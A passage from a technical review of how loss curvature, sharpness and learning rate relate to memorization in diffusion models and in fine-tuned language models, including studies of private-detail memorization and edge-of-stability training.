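The earlier two-parameter loss $\frac12(1-ab)^2$, whose minima have sharpness $a^2+b^2$, is an example. It is the loss of the one-neuron network $b\,\phi(ax)$ on the training point $x=1$ with label 1. The network computes the same function with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$, $b=0.1$, but the sharpness is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second.

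This weakens any claim that one trained model is better than another because its loss is flatter. It affects the noise test that Lee and colleagues used, since noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones. It also affects SAM, whose radius $\rho$ is the same for all weights.

The stability limit is less vulnerable because gradient descent acts on the actual parameters. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle at $a=b=1$ but not at $a=10$, $b=0.1$. The roughness bounds for small ReLU networks hold even for the flattest parameters, so they restrict the function itself.

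That reply is weaker for networks with normalization layers, which U-Nets usually contain. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by 10 leaves the output practically unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by 100. Gradient steps also tend to increase the norm of these weights, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. A U-Net could therefore partly satisfy the limit on sharpness by increasing some of its weights rather than by learning a smoother score. The one-dimensional theorems are about networks without normalization layers, so they do not address this possibility.

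### Curvature as a sign of copying

Several recent papers use curvature to detect memorized images, but they do not measure sharpness in the parameters. The input curvature that Sule and colleagues tracked during training is

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \|\nabla_x^2\,\ell(w,x)\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squares of all second derivatives of the loss $\ell$ on an image $x$ with respect to its pixels. Rescaling the weights without changing the function does not affect this quantity, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply to it.

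On ImageNet, the average curvature at held-out images fell, then rose once the model was copying heavily. The held-out loss kept falling throughout, so it would not have revealed the copying. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the relative gap between curvature at training and held-out images exceeds a threshold, which avoids generating thousands of images to look for copies. But the gap peaked only after about 100,000 steps, when most of the models had already begun to memorize, so waiting for the peak would be too late.

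They also define memorization by a counterfactual, which is how much more likely the model is to generate an image than it would have been without that image in its training set. They first bound the corresponding change in the loss. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound has the form

$$C + \tfrac32\,\kappa\,d^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature at the image for a model trained without it and $d$ is the distance to the nearest other training image. An isolated image in a strongly curved region can therefore affect the model most. When Sule and colleagues retrained models without their ten most-copied images, the change in loss roughly followed the curvature until the models were heavily overfitted. The constant $C$ can grow with the size of the data set, and they call the bound a plausibility argument.

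Other work uses the curvature of the learned density. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), Jeon and colleagues showed that memorized images correspond to sharp, isolated peaks in this density. They reduced copying by choosing the starting noise from smoother regions. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) also uses curvature, but to find memorized parts of an image. A model's samples hardly vary in regions it has memorized. Some regions also vary little in the data, so the method subtracts the curvature of a less-trained or unconditional model.

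The curvature of the log-density is the first derivative of the score, so it is the measure most directly related to the derivative penalties. Sharpness in the parameters is only partly linked to any of these measures. The first layer of a network multiplies the image by its weights, so a small change in the image has the same effect there as some change in the weights. Following an argument by Ma and Ying, Sule and colleagues use this fact to bound how steeply the loss changes with the image by how steeply it changes with the weights. The bound covers slopes at training images, not the curvature between them, where a copying score has to switch from one image to the next.

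### The regularizers side by side

The table summarizes the methods. Ruthotto and Treister provide the evidence for the two penalties, Lee and colleagues for SAM, and Wu and colleagues for the learning rate.

| Method | What it restrains | Who sets the strength | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | Magnitude of the velocity or score | The researcher or held-out data | Samples stay near the starting noise if it is strong | Errors of 0.23 to 0.78 on six densities, rising on finer grids |
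| Derivative penalty | Variation of the velocity across the whole box | Held-out data, separately at each time | A spline grid grows exponentially with dimension | Errors of 0.05 to 0.21 on the same densities, stable on finer grids |
| Score smoothing | Dominance of the nearest training image | The researcher, through temperature and number of neighbours | Neighbour search and often slightly worse FID | New images from a model trained on 1,200 animal photographs |
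| SAM | Rise of the loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights | The researcher, by tuning $\rho$ | Two gradients per step | Better FID and robustness to rounding on CIFAR-10, with no test for copying |
| Finite learning rate | Sharpness and, in small networks, weighted bending | The practitioner, with one rate for all noise levels | No extra computation, but training diverges if the rate is too high | Ten points in the plane, copied at a rate of 0.05 but not at 2 |

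## Language models: when a larger learning rate memorizes more

When researchers fine-tuned language models on text that contained private details, the models retained more of those details at higher learning rates. This contrasts with the best evidence that a large learning rate prevents copying, which comes from a diffusion model of ten points in the plane.

### Next-token training

A language model learns to predict each token of a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

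$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to the actual next token. The loss approaches zero only if all these probabilities approach 1.

The denoising score matching loss has a single minimizer, but many functions can fit the next-token loss almost exactly, because it depends only on the model's output after passages that occur in the training text. Although these functions can continue new text differently, they all memorize. After any passage that occurs once in the training text, they continue with the words that followed it there.

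During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, models usually stay far from fitting the data exactly because most passages appear only once or a few times. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. They added book passages to the data, 500 at each of several repetition counts up to 128. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, no model reproduced the next 50 exactly if the passage had appeared fewer than eight times. The largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 passages repeated 128 times.

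The usual optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The learning rate rises during a short warm-up and later falls to between 0 and 10 per cent of its maximum. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more specialized data set, often for several epochs.

### Testing for the edge of stability

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models with 43 to 787 million parameters during pretraining with AdamW. They located the stability limit by simulation. Measuring the sharpness alone would not have been enough, because momentum, Adam's rescaling and differences in curvature between mini-batches all shift the limit.

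At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each mini-batch with its quadratic approximation and held Adam's rescaling fixed. They then ran 25 or 50 steps on these approximations at a range of learning rates, typically from 0.6 to 1.4 times the actual one. A run counted as an explosion if the parameters moved beyond a very large cutoff. They classified training as at the edge of stability if the lowest learning rate that caused an explosion was within 10 per cent of the actual one.

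One obstacle was that the quadratic approximation diverges at every learning rate $\eta$, because it has directions of negative curvature, in which the loss bends downwards. Along a direction with curvature $-c$, each step multiplies the displacement by $1+\eta c$, which exceeds 1 for any positive $\eta$. With $c = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the displacement grows 117-fold in 50 steps. At 0.01 the same growth takes about 480 steps, so a lower rate only delays the divergence. Actual training stays stable, so the true loss must depart from the quadratic before the parameters move far.

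Cai and colleagues call this situation the edge of convexity if the strongest negative curvature is small compared with the strongest positive curvature, at most a tenth as large in their tests. They describe it as always present in language-model pretraining, though 79 of 90 checkpoints met the criterion at the three lowest peak learning rates. They added a quadratic penalty just strong enough to cancel the estimated negative curvature, in order to isolate the instability that does depend on the learning rate.

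A point with negative curvature is not a minimum, so theorems about linearly stable minima do not apply to these checkpoints. The roughness bounds that also hold away from minima apply only to networks with one hidden layer.

With the negative curvature cancelled, 54 of the same 90 checkpoints were at the edge of stability. At peak learning rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 checkpoints were, and for 38 of them the simulation diverged even at its lowest learning rate. Training can still succeed beyond the estimated limit. The largest model did best with a peak rate of 0.0025, although at least four of its ten checkpoints at that rate were beyond the limit. Much higher rates led to a worse final loss.

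Lowering the learning rate often moved training permanently away from the edge of stability. With a peak learning rate of 0.002, no later checkpoint was at the edge after a sudden cut to 60 per cent of the peak or less. After a cut to 70 per cent, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints with a peak of 0.008, seven with a peak of 0.004 and none with a peak of 0.0005. In the earlier experiment with a small image classifier, the sharpness rose to its new limit soon after the cut. A language model can instead finish pretraining with its sharpness well below the limit, so that stability no longer restrains its curvature.

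Small batches had a similar effect. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, training stayed near the edge for most of the run. With batches of 256, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and at later ones no simulated rate caused an explosion. Cai and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the smaller batches also had lower rates, and the comparison does not separate the effect of batch size from that of learning rate.

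### Pretraining without decay

If a falling learning rate lets curvature rise, keeping the rate constant might leave a flatter model. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. After the warm-up, one schedule held the rate at 0.0003 to the end. The others lowered it to 10 per cent of that value or to zero. Some did this over the whole run, along a straight line or a cosine curve, and others only during the last quarter.

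They then fine-tuned each model on examples of instructions and good responses. The table compares the constant rate with the best result from any decaying schedule. The benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning come from different sets of tasks.

| Measure | 1B, constant | 1B, best with decay | 8B, constant | 8B, best with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss before fine-tuning | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.119 | 1.992 |
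| Benchmark average before fine-tuning | 58.0 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| Benchmark average after fine-tuning | 54.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

The constant rate was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The order was the same for the smaller model trained on 2 trillion tokens, where the average after fine-tuning was 50.4 with the constant rate and 49.7 with the best decaying schedule. The gains are small, and in the runs in the table they came from tests of instruction following and truthfulness. A decaying schedule had the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at both sizes.

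Yano and colleagues suggest that flatness is the reason. Fine-tuning moves the parameters, and in a flat region this should do less damage to what the model has learned. They measured the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which reflects average curvature rather than the sharpness that determines stability. Models trained with a decaying learning rate ended with sums about two to three times as high as those trained at a constant rate. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, higher curvature was associated with lower scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.709).

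With only one model for each of seven schedules, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. Decay changes the loss as well as the curvature, and nobody varied the curvature alone, for example with sharpness-aware minimization. The smaller constant-rate model also did best with a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.0001 for all the decayed ones. It may have adapted better partly because it could take larger steps, which would fit a flatter starting point but does not establish it. The study did not measure memorization.

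### Private details in fine-tuned models

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured how the learning rate affects memorization in Pythia models, a family of open language models. They used three data sets:

- student essays that contain names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details
- APEX, a set of invented job applications from which the model has to extract contact details
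- MedCase, a set of published clinical cases with invented patient identifiers, for which the model has to give the diagnosis.

To test what the models remembered from APEX and MedCase, the researchers removed the application or case from the prompt and left only the question and the person's name or identifier, so a model could answer correctly only from memory. For the essays, they measured how well the model predicted each private detail from the text before it.

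They scored details from the training data and from held-out documents in four ways, and checked how well each score separated the two groups. Their measure is

$$2\left|\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where AUC is the probability that a random detail from the training data scores higher than a random held-out one. It is 0 when the score is no better than chance and 1 when it separates the groups perfectly. A value of 0.5 normally means that the training detail scores higher 75 per cent of the time.

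The main sweep covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005, models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and training sets of 20 to 3,268 examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest validation loss. The average of the memorization scores rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series, each covering one model size and one training set. The size of the increase depended strongly on the score.

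| Score | What it measures | Essays, lowest to highest rate | MedCase, lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Average probability per token of the private detail | Near 0 to about 0.5 | About 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Loss++ | Log-probability relative to the model's own range of predictions | Similar to probability | Similar to probability |
| Exposure | Rank of the true detail among up to 63 alternatives of the same type | Similar to TRA where measured | Similar to TRA where measured |
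| Target reference advantage (TRA) | Log-probability minus that of a model trained on the other half of the data | About 0.45 to 0.6 | Flat near 0.65 |

A higher learning rate greatly increased memorization on MedCase as measured by the probability score, but barely changed it as measured by TRA. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that a larger step makes the model more confident in general, and that TRA cancels out this general increase because the reference model is trained at the same rate.

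The measure may also contribute to the flat line, because it shows how reliably a score separates the groups, not how far apart they are. TRA removes differences in how hard the details are to guess, so it can detect weak memorization that the probability score misses. If every training detail already stands out slightly at a low learning rate, stronger memorization at a high rate may hardly change the TRA result. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that the amount of memorization stayed the same.

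### Whether higher rates simply train further

Training for more epochs does not explain why memorization increases with the learning rate. On the essays, the 70-million-parameter model memorized least at the smallest rate, even though it took nine or ten epochs to reach its lowest validation loss there and only three to five at the higher rates. On MedCase with at least 200 cases, the lowest validation loss came at the first epoch for every rate up to 0.0001.

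However, comparing runs by epoch ignores step size. Four epochs at 0.0001 go about four times as far along the gradient flow as ten epochs at 0.00001. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore also compared runs at equal training loss. On MedCase, smaller rates gave lower probability scores at every loss level. Even when training loss was close to zero in all runs, the scores for the smallest and largest of the three rates in this comparison differed by 0.3 to 0.4. Measured by TRA, the gap was about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and about 0.05 for the smaller one.

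The essay runs supported the same conclusion only for the early part of training, because the training loss never fell below about 1.5 at the smallest learning rate. Over the range of training loss that all the runs reached, the smallest rate gave the least memorization by every score.

Two models with equal training loss may have learned different things. During MedCase training, the prompt contains both the case and the patient's identifier, so a model can predict the diagnosis by interpreting the case or by remembering which diagnosis goes with the identifier. A higher learning rate could make the model rely more on memory without changing the loss. This would explain the result, but the experiment did not measure the two ways of predicting the diagnosis separately.

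Another test trained the model on one example per step. On MedCase, a single pass of this training led to as much memorization as 70 epochs of ordinary training at the same learning rate, in which 16 cases share each step. On the essays, several epochs of ordinary training led to more memorization than the single pass, probably because the private details are only a few tokens in a long document.

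These results support the researchers' guess that a large step stores more of an example before updates from other examples can erase it. In a separate experiment with 20 clinical cases among 2,000 job applications, a model trained for 24 epochs at the standard rate gave the memorized diagnoses over 4,000 times the probability that its reference model did. A model trained at a lower rate was still at chance after 129 epochs. Each model was trained only once, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they have not established why the rate matters.

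Higher learning rates also made predictions on held-out text worse. The loss rose with the learning rate on all three data sets, slowly up to 0.0002 and sharply at 0.0005. In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, by contrast, higher rates over a similar numerical range improved the best samples generated before copying began.

An explicit penalty did much better than changing the rate. For each token, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added

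$$w\,\max(0,\ \mathrm{TRA}_t-\epsilon)$$

to the loss, where $\mathrm{TRA}_t$ is the token's advantage over the reference model and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. With $w=1$, the model stops learning a token once its advantage exceeds the threshold. In a set where 1 per cent of the examples contained random secret numbers, this reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model, with very little loss of accuracy. Weight decay and dropout barely reduced memorization at settings that left the model useful.

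### Why the direction differs from diffusion models

Part of the difference comes from how the experiments measure progress. Marion and Wu measured the later onset at higher rates on their normalized time axis, not in steps alone. The language-model study compares runs at the lowest validation loss or at equal training loss, so its results do not directly contradict theirs.

Both sets of results show that the learning rate affects more than the speed of training. In the fine-tuned models, a larger rate shifted training towards memorizing individual examples.

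The theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns where training can settle, whereas the main language-model sweep stopped at the lowest validation loss. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the MedCase runs that continued until the training loss was almost zero still memorized more at higher learning rates, at least by the probability score.

Fine-tuning may behave differently from training from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned most of what the examples have in common, so a larger share of what remains to be learned may be specific to individual examples. Studies of batch size provide some indirect evidence of a difference. Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same total amount of text, with batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. Smaller batches reduced verbatim recall, by up to about 90 tokens in a 500-token continuation of the most repeated passages.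 In MedCase fine-tuning, reducing the batch to one example increased memorization instead. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the opposite results to pretraining, and neither tested the effect of learning rate when training from scratch.

A more specific explanation is that the effect depends on the kind of information being learned. In one-dimensional diffusion, a large learning rate can discourage copying because a function that copies the training points has to bend sharply between them. But a phone number or a random identifier has no smooth pattern for a model to learn instead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed that such patterns matter by varying the rule that generated a secret number in each job application. When the model could learn the rule, it had memorized almost nothing by the time its validation loss was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, the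 model associated the number with the applicant's name.

Memorizing a rare fact may also require little sharpness, as in neural shattering, where each neuron fits only a few examples. If language models store private details in a similar way, the stability limit would do little to prevent it. This is still conjecture for language models, but it is consistent with the experiment on cars and trucks at the edge of stability, where larger steps sped up learning of mislabeled images and outliers.

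The cross-entropy loss could weaken the limit further. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one probability $p$. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two output scores is $p(1-p)$. This falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.0001 at $p=0.9999$, so the curvature almost disappears as $p$ approaches 1. With squared error, the curvature with respect to the output stays the same however good the fit is. A network's outputs can become more sensitive to its weights during training, which would offset some of this flattening. None of these language-model studies tests how much the choice of loss contributes to the learning rate's effect on memorization.
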